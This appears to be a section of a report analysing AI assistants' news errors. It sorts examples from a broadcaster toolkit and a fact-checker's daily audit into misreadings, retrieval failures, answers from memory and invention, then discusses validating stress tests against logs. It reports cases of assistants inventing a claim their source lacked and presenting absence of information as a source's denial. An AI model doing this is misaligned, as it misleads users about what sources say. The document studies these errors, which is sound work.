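### Misreadings and bad retrieval

An assistant that answers from documents can fail because it found the wrong text or because it misread the right one. Only the second is a reading-comprehension error. The EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) describes individual mistakes in enough detail to suggest which was which:

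| Assistant's answer | What the source contained | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Putin has been president for 25 years | A statement that he has *ruled* for 25 years | Misreading |
| US tariffs covered "fentanyl-related items" | Tariffs as a punishment for inaction on fentanyl trafficking | Misreading |
| Francis is the Pope (May 2025) | The name of the new Pope, Leo XIV | Memory over source |
| Sweden has not joined NATO | An article from 2023, now outdated | Retrieval |
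| Only certain regions had bird-flu restrictions | No such statement | Invention |

The Toolkit classifies both the Pope and NATO answers as out-of-date information, although the faults were probably different. ChatGPT cited a page with the right answer but apparently answered from memory, as models do in knowledge-conflict tests. Copilot relayed its article accurately, but the article was too old. Better reading would have fixed only ChatGPT's answer.

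In another answer, Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's site about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not. This resembles the failures in abstention tests.

The British fact-checking organization Full Fact found other reading errors. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* reports that Full Fact put the same 22 questions to five chatbots every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. The answers were usually correct. One question was how many migrants had reached the UK in small boats in the first half of 2026. Gemini took the total up to 1 August, 14,526, and subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals to get 12,210. The subtraction is correct, but the result includes the arrivals on 1 August. A DROP question could test for this kind of mistake.

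Full Fact's daily questioning also revealed inconsistencies that a benchmark would miss if it used each question only once. When asked when England had last won a major football trophy, several chatbots gave the right year, 2025, on some days and 2022 on others.

Some errors could come from either the model's memory or an outdated page. DeepSeek, for example, named Keir Starmer as prime minister on 15 September, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July. Citations only partly help to identify the cause, because an assistant may have read just an extract of the page it cites.

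The frequency formula shows why the distinction matters to a developer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a search finds a passage containing the answer for 80% of questions. The model answers 95% of those correctly, and 20% of the others from memory. Overall accuracy is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 20%, or 80%. If the model never misread a passage that contained the answer, accuracy would rise only to 84%. The remaining 16 points of error come from questions where the search failed.

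The audits don't report these shares. The Toolkit gives one or two examples of each kind of error, too few to show how common each kind is. News also goes out of date faster than most text, so retrieval may cause a smaller share of errors in a system that answers from contracts or medical records.

### Scoring the same systems both ways

None of these audits stress-tested the assistants it examined, so they can't show whether a chatbot that resists distractors makes fewer mistakes in use, or whether one that follows altered passages is less likely to make errors such as naming the wrong Pope.

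Checking whether stress tests predict a deployed system's accuracy would require a random sample of its logged inputs, including the documents its search returned. Testers would sort the inputs by type, score the answers, and run stress tests of the same types on the same version of the system. They could then use the formula to predict accuracy from the stress-test scores and compare the result with the accuracy on the logged inputs. A mismatch would mean that the artificial examples were harder or easier than the real ones, or that the testers had missed an important type of input.

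Logs are a better source than stress tests for how often a rare type of input occurs, but they may contain too few examples to measure accuracy on it. If distractors occur in 2% of inputs, a sample of 1,000 contains about 20. That is enough to estimate their frequency to within about one percentage point, but an accuracy of 60% on 20 examples has a margin of error of about 21 points. A stress test with 1,000 distractors reduces the margin to 3 points, so it measures accuracy better, provided that its examples resemble the real ones.

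Testers would also need many systems to find out whether stress tests rank them correctly. IFPG found that accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question, so there are real differences between chatbots to predict. But with only seven chatbots, the correlation between their stress-test ranking and their accuracy ranking would have to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.
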